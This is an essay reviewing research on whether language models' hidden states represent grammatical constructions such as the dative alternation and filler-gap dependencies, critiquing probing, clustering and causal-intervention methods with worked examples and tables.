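Energy distance could also rise because the sentences in a group resemble one another more. Suppose the centres of two groups are 1 apart, and two sentences in the same group are typically 2 apart. In a space with many dimensions, sentences in different groups are then about √5 apart, and the squared energy distance is about 0.47. If sentences in the same group are typically only 1 apart, the squared energy distance rises to about 0.83, though the centres haven't moved. A tier of ditransitives that nearly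 all have "him", "her" or "them" as the recipient could easily be more uniform than one with more varied recipients.

Several results suggest that the words do carry the preference. Hawkins and colleagues trained linear regressions to predict the human ratings from the hidden states of sentences with pronoun recipients. In the largest version of GPT-2 they tested, the earliest layers predicted the ratings well at the verb, before either noun phrase had appeared. They infer that the information comes directly from the verb's starting vector. Yao and Todd (2024), in *BERT's Insights Into the English Dative and Genitive Alternations*, likewise predicted the order of the noun phrases from BERT's vectors, even without context.

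The two versions come with different words in ordinary text, too. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 sentences of each kind and found that the recipient was a person or other animate being in 95.1% of the ditransitives but 71% of the prepositional datives. A model that encoded only animacy would therefore partly separate the two versions.

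There is some evidence that models also distinguish the versions independently of the verb. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, gave Llama 2 several sentences of one version, all with the same verb, followed by the start of another sentence with that verb. They then trained a classifier to tell from the hidden state at this last verb which version had come before. On verbs left out of its training, the classifier was almost perfectly accurate from layer 5 on. A trace of "to" from the earlier sentences might be enough for the classifier to succeed, and its accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the hidden states are. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the verb is all Llama 2 encodes about the alternation.

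### Comparing the two versions of one pair

DAIS already contains the sentences for a much better test, because it has both versions of every pair. For each tier $t$, a researcher could calculate the average distance between them:

$$g_t=\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i\in t}\left\|h_i^{\mathrm{dit}}-h_i^{\mathrm{prep}}\right\|$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of pairs in the tier, and $h_i^{\mathrm{dit}}$ and $h_i^{\mathrm{prep}}$ are the sentence vectors of the ditransitive and prepositional versions of pair $i$. The verb, the recipient and the thing given are the same in both, so they can't create the gap. Only pairs of similar length should be compared, because "to" is a larger share of the average in a shorter sentence.

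If $g_t$ is the same in every tier, as in the imaginary model, differences in vocabulary probably explain the order of the tiers. If $g_t$ grows with the strength of the preference, vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. Even then, the hidden states might reflect the oddness of a sentence, because one version of a strongly one-sided pair sounds odd ("Maria asked some questions to him").

Rakshit and Goldberg could also repeat their analysis with both versions of every pair in each tier, so that the two groups had identical verbs and noun phrases. Their paper and conference poster describe only the comparison between preferred versions. A simpler check would be to average the words' starting vectors, which contain no information about context, and see whether the tiers fall in the same order. The early rise in divergence suggests that Pythia's layers add information to these vectors, but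 that information could be a sharper distinction between pronouns and full noun phrases.

Neither check would show whether individual sentences belong to a construction by degrees, because the tier results are group averages, and an average can change smoothly even when each case is all-or-nothing. Suppose every sentence lay at one of two points, one for each construction, and the share of sentences at their own construction's point fell steadily from 95% in tier 1 to 60% in tier 5. Separation would also fall steadily from tier to tier, although no sentence lay between the two points. Plotting each sentence's position against its own rating, with the words held constant, would test gradience more directly.

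### Are a verb's preferences part of the construction?

Rakshit and Goldberg would probably object to distinguishing the construction from the words in it. On a usage-based view, people learn the ditransitive from the sentences they hear, including which verbs and recipients usually appear in it, so there may be no ditransitive left once those are removed. In their poster, they attribute the separation to the verbs and to the length and definiteness of the noun phrases, so they don't regard these as confounds. Weissweiler and colleagues argue that linguistic generalizations aren't rules, and similarly reject tests that require a pattern to work the same way whatever words fill it.

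This is a fair description of the theory, but it weakens the experiment as evidence. If verb preferences count as part of the construction, any system that encodes verbs, even a list of word frequencies, will produce some ordering by tier. A lexicalist, who thinks each verb's dictionary entry lists the patterns it takes, would predict the same result. The finding is therefore consistent with the usage-based approach but does not favour it over lexicalism, its main rival.

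General word-order patterns could also contribute to the preferences. Yao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on about 88 million words after removing the sentences they had identified as datives. The models still favoured the ditransitive when the recipient was short. This preference gradually disappeared as the researchers reordered sentences in other training sets so that long phrases increasingly came first. A sentence's place in tier 1 may therefore partly reflect a tendency to put short phrases first, which isn't specific to either construction.

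The inference from preference to meaning is even weaker. A strong preference for "donated the books to the library" counts as a good fit, but Rakshit and Goldberg point out that "donate" resists the ditransitive although its meaning is suitable. Linguists also disagree about how much the two versions differ in meaning. Bresnan and Nikitina, in *On the Gradience of the Dative Alternation*, argue that some of the standard evidence for a difference is unsound, and that some apparent contrasts in grammaticality are really judgments about what is likely. Bresnan and Hay (2008) treat the versions as paraphrases with overlapping meanings. Constructionists count typical information structure, such as which participant is already under discussion, as part of a construction's function, so "function-infused" would fit the evidence better than "meaning-infused".

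### When London is a person

A more direct test of meaning is to keep a word the same and see how its hidden state changes with the construction. "I sent the letter to London" normally means the letter went to a city. In "I sent London the letter", London is more likely to be a person, or perhaps an office, because the ditransitive usually requires a recipient that can possess something.

Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, developed a way to measure such changes. They started with words that people had rated on properties such as having a face or bringing a place to mind. They then trained a model to predict a word's ratings from its BERT vectors, averaged or grouped over many occurrences. Given the vector for a single occurrence, the trained model estimates how person-like or place-like the word is in that sentence.

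One test swapped the subject and object of 486 sentences, and nouns were predicted to be more animate as subjects than as objects. Another compared "a beautiful three days" with "three beautiful days". The first pattern treats the days as a single unit, and the features that rose most for its nouns were "measure", "one", "green", "unit" and "grow". "Measure", "one" and "unit" fit that reading, although the extra "a" could account for "one". "Green" and "grow" do not fit it, and show that the predictions are noisy.

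Ranganathan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *semantic-features*, applied the method to the dative alternation. For "London" in layer 8 of BERT, the predicted ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, were:

| Feature | "I sent London the letter" | "I sent the letter to London" |
|---|---|---|
| Moves like a living thing | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| Has a body | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Has human intentions | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Has a face | 0.71 | 0.19 |
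| Talks | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Has a fixed location | 1.83 | 3.43 |
| Brings a setting to mind | 2.59 | 4.43 |

All seven features moved in the expected direction, so BERT's hidden state for London is more person-like in the ditransitive. But it is still more place-like than person-like, averaging 2.21 on the two place features and 0.89 on the five person features.

They repeated the test with 450 pairs, made from 15 names that could be people or places (such as "Jordan" and "Dakota"), six verbs and five senders. In BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller relative called ALBERT, the names were almost always more person-like in the ditransitive and more place-like in the prepositional version. The change in person features went against this pattern in only 3 of 36 combinations of model and layer. The changes were largest in layers 6 to 9.

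These comparisons are within pairs, so the verb, the name and the thing sent can't explain the shift. They are therefore better evidence for an effect of the construction than the ordering of the tiers is, and they concern a difference in meaning that linguists had predicted. They don't test gradience, because Ranganathan and colleagues chose only pairs in which a human judge read the name as a person in one version and a place in the other.

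The word "to" remains a problem because place names often follow words like "to" and "in", so the average vectors used for training may contain traces of those neighbours. The trained model could then use a preceding preposition as a sign of a place, and its absence as a sign of a person. Chronis and colleagues acknowledge that, with a method like theirs, it is uncertain which effects come from BERT and which come from the model trained on top of it. A sentence such as "I apologised to London" would help separate the two, because "London" follows "to" but must refer to someone who can accept an apology.

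## Clusters that correspond to no known construction

The experiments so far all began with a construction that linguists had already identified, and researchers then looked for it in a model's hidden states. Dunn and Eida went the other way. They searched for groups of sentences that a model keeps apart although linguists see only one construction. They report that such groups are easy to find, and they conclude that probing studies suffer from confirmation bias. Their argument has three steps:

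1. Researchers test only constructions that linguists already believe in. If a model separates the construction, that confirms the analysis, and if it doesn't, the model gets the blame.
2. The same methods also confirm constructions that somebody has invented.
3. Confirmation therefore carries little weight.

They illustrate the danger with a speaker who knows 10,000 constructions and a model that has learned 9,000 of them. Coverage of 90% is high, but the model might also have learned 20,000 constructions that no speaker has, and a study of known constructions would miss them.

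The first step is a fair description of most of the field. The second depends on two experiments.

### Five invented names

Dunn and Eida collected 100 sentences for each of five clause types from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts with grammatical annotation. They made up five names for constructions, including "Pristine Exemplar" and "Reverted Focus". In each prompt, they gave GPT-4 one of these names, an example sentence and six more sentences, and asked it to pick the three that were instances of the construction. All the sentences in a prompt belonged to the same clause type, so there was no right answer.

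Dunn and Eida ran 100 prompts for every combination of name and clause type, and measured how consistently GPT-4 grouped or separated each pair of sentences. A pair that it grouped together twice and separated once would score 66%. The averages ranged from 90.3% to 94.5%, which they take as a sign that GPT-4 was applying a stable distinction of its own.

They don't report what random choices would score, which is surprisingly high. Each prompt's six sentences make 15 pairs, so 100 prompts contain 1,500 pairings, drawn from the 4,950 possible pairs of 100 sentences. If the six sentences are chosen at random each time, about 1,300 different pairs appear, about 1,100 of them only once. A pair that appears only once can't be inconsistent, so it scores 100%.

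For the other pairs, random choices put two sentences on the same side 40% of the time. If a pair appears twice, the two choices match with probability 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%. The pair scores 100% if they match and 50% if they don't, for an average of 76%. Over all the pairs, random choices would score about 97% if every pair counts equally, or 94% if pairs count in proportion to how often they appear.

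GPT-4's scores of 90–95% are no better than that baseline. But Dunn and Eida don't say whether they left out the pairs that turned up only once. If they did, the baseline is about 76% and GPT-4 scored well above it, so its scores are hard to interpret.

They also conclude from the similar scores for all five invented names that the names had no influence, but the scores only measure consistency within each name. GPT-4 could have sorted the sentences one way for "Pristine Exemplar" and quite differently for "Reverted Focus", and still have scored 93% for both. Testing whether the names had an influence requires comparing the sorts it produced under different names.

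A further result is harder to attribute to chance. Dunn and Eida used k-means to divide each set of 100 sentences into two groups according to which ones GPT-4 had picked together. Between 71% and 81% of the sentences, depending on the clause type, had only appeared with members of their own group. If they pooled all five names, each sentence had about 30 partners, and random choices would have scattered those over both groups. So GPT-4's choices probably did follow some stable pattern, but it could have been picking short sentences, or sentences about a certain kind of subject. "All tropical cyclones are driven by high heat content waters" ended up in one group and "Pressure for change is driven by the wish of women ..." in the other, and the difference between those two is plainly not grammatical.

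### Cutting a construction in half

In the second experiment, Dunn and Eida ran the same 500 sentences through Pythia-1.4B and averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens over the last two layers. They first checked that a linear classifier could tell the five real clause types apart. Then, for each type, they used k-means to divide its 100 sentences into two groups and trained a classifier to recover the groups.

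They repeated everything with vectors meant to contain less vocabulary and more grammar. For each sentence they put the words in random order, computed a vector for the scrambled version, and subtracted it:

$$g = s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{shuffled}}$$

The table gives f-scores, which combine the share of the classifier's picks that are correct with the share of the target sentences it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

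| Clause type | Example | Real types | Real types, after subtraction | Invented halves | Invented halves, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intransitive | One little boy stands up | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Transitive, noun phrase | They just built a hotel in Syria | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Transitive, clause | Quinn realized that he should be going | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
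| Passive | Boarding will be denied by the airline | 0.91 | 0.85 | – | 0.99 |
| Ditransitive | I give his case some thought | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The invented halves score higher than the real constructions. Dunn and Eida argue that this method would have confirmed a linguist's proposal that each clause type was two constructions.

It's hard to know what the subtraction removes. The average of Pythia's starting vectors doesn't depend on word order, so subtraction leaves exactly zero there, and anything left in the later layers must come from word order. But a model can infer some of the grammar from scrambled words. For example, "gave", two people and a book probably come from a ditransitive. The subtraction therefore also removes some syntax, as Dunn and Eida acknowledge. Using a single random order also adds noise, which averaging over many orders would reduce. The fall from around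 0.92 to 0.85 could come from lost vocabulary, lost syntax or noise.

### A hundred points on a line

The larger problem is that k-means created the labels for the two groups from the same vectors the classifier then used to predict those labels.

Suppose 100 points lie on a line at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. They form no groups, but k-means set to find two will still cut the line within a point of the middle, because any other cut leaves some points closer to the other group's centre. Suppose a classifier is then trained on 80 of the points to predict their k-means group and tested on the other 20, and this is repeated until every point has been tested. The classifier needs only a threshold near 50.5. It might misclassify points right next to the cut, so it will typically get at least 98 of the 100 right.

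So we should expect an f-score of 0.98 from evenly spread points. Even the silhouette score is about 0.62 here, not far below the 0.75 for the two obvious pairs {0, 2} and {8, 10}.

Statisticians call this mistake circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall change in a set of neurons, divide them by their activity at the start, and then find that those that were less active at the start became more active. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 2,000 data sets of 100 points, each drawn from a single normal distribution. They divided each data set into three clusters and used an ordinary test to check whether two of the clusters had different centres. The test found a difference far too often.

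Holding some data back doesn't solve the problem. In *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, Chen and Witten (2022) ran k-means on a training set only, then assigned each test point to a cluster according to its nearest neighbours. The statistical test still failed badly, because the test points' labels still depended on their positions. Cross-validation doesn't fix Dunn and Eida's result either, since k-means had already labelled all 100 sentences. Chen and Witten solve the problem by comparing the observed gap only with the gaps in data that would have produced the same clusters.

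### Why it works in 2,048 dimensions

Circular labels don't guarantee a high score when sentence vectors have 2,048 dimensions, as they do in Pythia-1.4B. If the sentences varied equally in all directions, a classifier trained on 80 of them would learn very little about where k-means had divided them and do only slightly better than guessing on the other 20. The high f-scores suggest that a few directions account for much of the variation. By a rough calculation, one direction with a fifth of the variance is enough for well over 90% accuracy if the rest is spread evenly over about 50 others.

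Hidden states often do vary like this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in some models with very large activations, one or two directions hold 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) found that Pythia-1.4B also has very large activations, with the largest reaching 2,350 times the median. Such values tend to occur at the first token or at punctuation marks.

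A first token with very large values, like a full stop with such values, could make k-means separate short sentences from long ones, because it makes up a larger share of a short sentence's average. But Dunn and Eida report that length alone can't explain their groups. Subtracting the scrambled sentence's average should also cancel most of this effect, because both sentences have the same length, but the scores stayed high.

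These activations are weaker in the last one or two layers, which Dunn and Eida used, but the last layer has outliers of its own, which are another candidate. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found that 36 of the 5,120 dimensions in the last layer of Pythia-12B take extreme values for most inputs. Those dimensions help the model predict common words such as "the". Standardizing every dimension, as Timkey and van Schijndel propose, would have been worth trying, though it wouldn't remove the effect of a topic or writing style that shows up in hundreds of dimensions.

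The passive result hints that the clustering produced very uneven groups. Dunn and Eida give no score for the passive before subtraction because, they write, the clustering formed a single group. K-means normally returns two groups when set to find two, so one of them was probably too small to train on, perhaps a single unusual sentence. Uneven groups also inflate f-scores. If one group has 95 of the 100 sentences, a classifier that assigns every sentence to it gets an f-score of 0.97 for that group. The paper doesn't give the group sizes.

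### What is left of the objection

The second step of the argument therefore fails as it stands. Li and colleagues took their labels from sentence templates, and Liu and Wu checked theirs by hand. Neither study derived its labels from the hidden states. A linguist couldn't have proposed Dunn and Eida's halves without first seeing Pythia's vectors, unless people can recognise a difference between the halves in the sentences.

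A study of known constructions can't discover unknown ones or estimate how many spurious ones a model has learned. A probe's success also doesn't show that its category is a construction. A probe trained on sentences labelled as being about cooking or football would be very accurate, but these categories are topics, not constructions.

The experiment also shows how much sentences vary within a construction. K-means put "You can change the color of a control" in one group and a similar sentence about changing a layout in the other, so neither the verb nor the clause pattern determined the split.

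### Checks that would catch it

Fixing the labels before computing any vectors removes the circularity. It also lets researchers test whether people recognize the category. Scivetti and Schneider had two annotators label the meanings of phrases like "day to day", and they agreed on 84% of the examples that both had labelled. Gorzoni and colleagues had five annotators label the Italian version, and they agreed even more closely. Nobody has run this test on Dunn and Eida's halves. If people could learn to predict which half a new sentence falls into, the distinction would be worth studying further.

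Permutation tests work for probes too, with a new probe trained on each set of shuffled labels. If $b$ of $B$ shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

so 100 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.0099. Just as shuffling among sentences with the same verb leaves the verb's effect in place, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among hidden states at the same position, so that a probe gets no credit for detecting position.

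But shuffling the labels would not have exposed the problem with k-means. On the line of 100 points, shuffled labels give about 50% accuracy and the k-means labels give 98%, so the split would appear highly significant. The labels are related to the points because k-means computed them from the points. The baseline therefore has to include the clustering step. A researcher could generate 100 artificial vectors from a single cloud with the same averages and covariances as the real ones, run k-means on them and train the classifier on the resulting labels. If that also produces an f-score of 0.97, then 0.97 on real sentences is no evidence of groups.

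Another version of this check replaces the model instead of the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar experiment that compared probes on a trained BERT model with probes on 100 copies that had random weights. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using averaged token vectors. Those on the trained model beat guessing at every layer but weren't significantly better than those on the random copies at any layer. A model with random weights still gives each word its own vector, which is apparently enough for a probe to do fairly well.

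The scores of 0.88 to 0.93 for real constructions, in the left half of the f-score table, also need to be compared with an untrained Pythia's. Many of the passives contain "by", and many of the clausal transitives contain "that", so an untrained model might score well above 0.5 from those words alone.

### Control tasks

Probes can also succeed by memorising words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and training a probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic content, so the probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

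They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an LSTM-based language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the meaningless one, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4) on ELMo's second layer than on its first.

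*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In a control task, a word always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. A probe might be bad at memorising and still good at learning syntax from a small training set, and the control task wouldn't reveal that.

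The obvious control for constructions is to give each verb or noun a random label. Scivetti and Schneider did this with nouns, found accuracy close to chance, and concluded that their probes were highly selective. But none of their test nouns had appeared in training, so a probe that had memorised every training noun would also have scored at chance. Their design guards against memorisation by keeping training and test nouns separate, and the control adds almost nothing to that.

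Gorzoni and colleagues divided the data more strictly. They allowed a noun to appear in both training and test, but never with the same label, so a probe that relied on the noun would be wrong rather than merely uncertain. This split would work well for argument structure. Researchers could train a probe on ditransitives with "call" ("Sam called Pat a taxi") and describing sentences with "find" ("Sam found Pat a nuisance"), then test it on "Sam called Pat a coward" and "Sam found Pat a chair". A probe that relied on the verbs would get every test sentence wrong.

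### Constructions found by an algorithm

Labels that are independent of the model can come from an algorithm as well as from a linguist's intuition. In *CxGBERT*, Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues (2020) used about 22,000 patterns extracted from text by an algorithm that Dunn had published in 2017. A typical pattern is a personal pronoun, "didn't", any verb and "how", as in "She didn't understand how". They gave BERT pairs of Wikipedia sentences and trained it to decide whether the two shared a pattern, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

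| Training | Accuracy on all patterns |
|---|---|
| BERT, full training set | 93.5% |
| BERT, 500 examples | 85.8% |
| BERT with its own layers frozen | 69.1% |
| LSTM on GloVe vectors, full training set | 62.4% |

The result for 500 examples is impressive because that's far fewer than one example per pattern, so BERT must have learned something general about what it means for two sentences to share a pattern. What it learned may be quite simple, though. Two sentences with the pattern above both contain "didn't" and "how", so BERT could do much of the task by looking for shared words in a similar order. The LSTM is a poor test of this because it would have to learn how to compare sentences from scratch. A direct count of shared words and parts of speech would be a better test.

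The result with BERT frozen is the most relevant to clustering, because training changed the hidden states in the other BERT runs. With a seven-layer classifier on top of the frozen model, accuracy was less than seven points above the LSTM's. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues suggest that the information is inside BERT but not in the output vector they used.

They also trained new copies of BERT on the same sentences grouped in different ways. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the copy trained on sentences grouped by shared pattern scored 79.8, compared with 80.9 for grouping by Wikipedia article and 28.2 for random grouping. The algorithm's patterns are therefore far from arbitrary, though sentences with the same pattern may also share vocabulary.

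These patterns may not be constructions. The 465 most frequent, each with over 10,000 sentences, include sequences such as a preposition followed by "his". Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues doubt that these count, because they have a form but no clear function. BERT did worst on this group, but with full training it still reached 72.5%. This supports Dunn and Eida's second step better than their own experiments do, because the algorithm that produced the labels did not use BERT's hidden states. It also makes the worry less serious, since the sequence of a preposition and "his" is common in English and not an artifact of BERT.

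## Whether the model uses the distinction

Hidden states can cluster perfectly by construction without the clusters affecting the model's predictions. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is +5 for ditransitives and −5 for resultatives, and the second varies between 0 and 0.1 for reasons unrelated to the construction. If the later layers predict the next word from the second number alone, setting the first to 0 everywhere would erase both clusters without changing any prediction.

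A Transformer's hidden states can contain information that no later layer uses, because each layer adds its output to the existing vector. Timkey and van Schijndel describe a similar case in GPT-2 and XLNet, where "rogue dimensions" dominate the distances between hidden states but barely affect predictions.

A causal intervention tests for use directly. The researcher changes a hidden state partway through the network, lets the remaining layers run, and checks whether the prediction changes as expected. (When Acevedo and colleagues removed syntactic centroids, they changed saved vectors and compared them, without running the rest of the model on the result.)

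### Swapping one part of a hidden state

Most interventions on syntax concern filler-gap constructions, in which a phrase stands away from its usual position. In "I know who the man likes", the filler "who" is the object of "likes", which leaves a gap after the verb. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, pair this sentence with "I know that the man likes", which still needs an object. A model should expect a full stop after the first and a word like "him" after the second. The simplest intervention has four steps:

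1. Run the model on "I know who the man likes" and save the hidden state of "likes" at some layer.
2. Run it on "I know that the man likes" up to the same layer.
3. Replace the hidden state of "likes" with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the probabilities of a full stop and "him".

If the full stop becomes much more likely, the hidden state of "likes" carried information about the gap, and the later layers used it. The verb itself can't explain the change, because it is the same in both sentences.

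This replaces everything in the hidden state. To isolate the gap, Boguraev and colleagues use distributed alignment search (DAS), which swaps the hidden state along a single direction. If $b$ is the hidden state in the sentence without a gap, $s$ the one in the sentence with a gap, and $a$ a direction of length 1, the new hidden state is

$$b' = b + \big((s-b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

With $b$ = (1, 4), $s$ = (5, 2) and $a$ = (1, 0), the result is (5, 4). The first number comes from the sentence with the gap, and the second stays the same. DAS learns $a$ from training pairs by adjusting it to maximize the swap's effect on the prediction, while the model's weights stay fixed.

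The effect is a log odds ratio. Here $p$ is a probability before the swap and $p'$ a probability after it:

$$\text{Effect}=\log\left(\frac{p(\text{him})}{p(\text{full stop})}\cdot\frac{p'(\text{full stop})}{p'(\text{him})}\right)$$

If "him" starts with a probability of 20% and the full stop with 2%, and the swap reverses them, the effect is log(10 × 10), or about 4.6. A swap that changes nothing scores 0.

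DAS trains the direction to change the output, so it might find a way of doing so that the model doesn't normally use. To be evidence that the model uses the distinction, the direction also has to work on sentences unlike the training ones and fail where the theory predicts it will.

### From questions to clefts

Boguraev and colleagues tested seven filler-gap constructions in Pythia, including embedded questions, relative clauses, clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and topicalization ("Actually, the boy the man liked"). They trained directions on some constructions and tested them on others, using 400 training and 400 test sentences.

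Directions trained on the other six constructions worked on the seventh, and far better than on two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other compared verbs like "ran", which take no object, with verbs like "liked". This second control used the same output words, a full stop and "him", so the directions' weaker effect on it shows that they weren't simply making full stops more likely everywhere.

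Their regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model implies these average effects:

| Test sentences | Swap at the filler | Swap at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction in training, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Construction left out, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Construction in training, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Construction left out, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

Animacy is whether the filler refers to a living thing ("who") or not ("what"). At the verb, changing the animacy reduces the direction's effect by about 4 points, while changing the construction reduces it by less than 1. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in human experiments, where a sentence pattern carries over more strongly between sentences that share words. Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation, because changing "who" to "what" usually also changes the word that competes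 with the full stop from "him" to "it". A direction that works partly by making "him" less likely would then have less effect.

The effect also depends on how similar the constructions are. With directions trained on a single construction, the effect at the verb was about 4 points larger when both constructions were inside the same kind of phrase. The effect at the filler and at the "the" after it was larger when both fillers were of the same type, such as question words.

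Common constructions also tended to transfer to rare ones. In a sample of 16,622 sentences, Boguraev and colleagues counted 308 embedded questions but only 20 clefts and 6 topicalizations. But seven constructions are too few to establish a trend, and two don't fit the pattern. Relative clauses were the most common but transferred little to the others, and topicalization was among the rarest but gained little from other constructions.

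The words inside a construction can also weaken the transfer. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) trained directions on ordinary embedded questions and tested them on questions with two joined verbs. "I know what she looked down and saw" sounds fine, while "I know what she drank whiskey and played" sounds wrong, although both have the same basic structure. The swap worked better for verb pairs that sounded more acceptable. Usage-based linguists would expect a construction's strength to depend on its words in this way.

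### Three attention heads

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that process syntactic constructions. In Pythia-1B, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output for the matching sentence. This requires no training, so it can't overfit.

The same three attention heads, all in the middle layers, stood out across seven filler-gap constructions. They carry information from the filler to the verb, where the model has to predict what comes next. They also stood out in 20 natural sentences, but not in a control task about capital cities that had similar distances between words.

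Kumon and Yanaka found no such common mechanism for "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question. The important heads differed among the eight contexts they tested, although linguists often treat these contexts as a family. Constructions that linguists group together therefore don't necessarily share a mechanism in the model.

They then multiplied the three heads' outputs by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences mostly rose with the factor, unless it was already near its maximum. Accuracy also rose on subject-verb agreement when other words separated the subject from the verb. The heads may therefore connect distant words in general, not just fillers and gaps.

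Kumon and Yanaka also found that DAS directions generalized poorly to sentences with new vocabulary and templates. This weakens the evidence for a shared mechanism from DAS alone, since Boguraev and colleagues' training and test sentences had similar templates and some of the same output words. The results from attention heads are better evidence. But *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) found that DAS directions learned in one language worked in others, including in tests with new output words for two of the three phenomena studied.

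### Units that respond to 67 phenomena

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) found less sharing in a much broader survey, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They studied all 67 phenomena in BLiMP, with 1,000 sentence pairs each, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit here is one dimension of the hidden state at one layer. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose activity at the last token differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

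The selection was stable: separate halves of the sentences for a phenomenon yielded 63% to 95% of the same units, compared with 1% by chance. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.61 percentage points, while removing random units lowered it by 1.68. The drop for the selected units ranged from 20.91 points in Gemma to 0.76 in DeepSeek, so their causal role is much clearer in some models than in others.

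Kryvosheieva and colleagues then measured how many units two phenomena had in common, averaged over pairs in the same category and pairs from different categories:

| Category | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun agreement | 68.91% | 10.10% |
| Subject and verb agreement | 40.29% | 9.47% |
| Pronoun agreement ("herself") | 23.10% | 7.78% |
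| Filler-gap | 13.18% | 5.16% |
| Argument structure | 12.61% | 7.28% |
| "Any" and "ever" | 6.78% | 3.45% |

Argument structure phenomena share only a few more units with one another than with other phenomena. BLiMP's argument structure sentences mostly test whether a verb can take an object or form a passive, so the low overlap is weak evidence about whether the model processes ditransitives and resultatives with the same mechanisms.

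The figure for filler-gap constructions doesn't necessarily conflict with the three shared heads, because the two methods detect different things. Heads move information between tokens, while the selected units respond to an error by the end of the sentence. A shared direction can also be spread thinly over thousands of units, and a search for the top 1% could easily miss it. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe their analyses as primarily correlational. They removed the units for one phenomenon and tested the model on that phenomenon, but they didn't test whether units shared by two phenomena matter for both.

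### Separate clusters, shared machinery

Two constructions can form distinct clusters and still depend on the same mechanism. Suppose the first number in a hidden state encodes which construction a sentence has, and the second encodes whether there is a gap:

| Sentence | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Question with a gap | (10, 1) |
| Matching sentence without a gap | (10, 0) |
| Cleft with a gap | (−10, 1) |
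| Matching sentence without a gap | (−10, 0) |

The questions lie 20 away from the clefts, so any clustering method would separate them. But if the later layers use only the second number to predict either a full stop or "him", the distinction between questions and clefts doesn't affect the prediction. Replacing the second number in (10, 0) with the cleft's gives (10, 1), the hidden state of a question with a gap, and this transfer would work just as well if the clusters were 200 apart.

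Conversely, two constructions could lie close together because they share vocabulary, while the model relies on different heads to process them. The distance between two clusters therefore doesn't measure how separately a model processes the constructions. None of these three studies measured both the distances between constructions and the transfer or overlap, so it is unknown how often distance and separate processing fail to match in real models.

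If the resultative and caused-motion clusters lay close together in a model, as they did in the Hamburg students' card sorts, that would be weak evidence that the model processes the two constructions in the same way. Testing this would require an intervention that transfers something from one construction to the other.

### Hiding words instead of changing hidden states

Some research described as causal changes the model's input rather than its hidden states. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain, 2025) uses the method that separated "so big that it fell over" from its look-alikes, which hides a word and records the probability the model assigns to it. A second test also hides another word and measures how much the prediction changes. These tests can show that a prediction depends on the surrounding words, but not which hidden states are responsible or whether a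 cluster plays any part.

Rozner and colleagues tested eight models from the BabyLM challenge, which limits training text to 10 million or 100 million words. Children probably hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13. The table compares the challenge's winning design at both sizes with the large version of RoBERTa:

| Test | 10 million words | 100 million words | RoBERTa, 30 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|
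| Telling "so big that it fell over" from look-alikes (chance is 50) | 85.2 | 93.5 | 99.4 |
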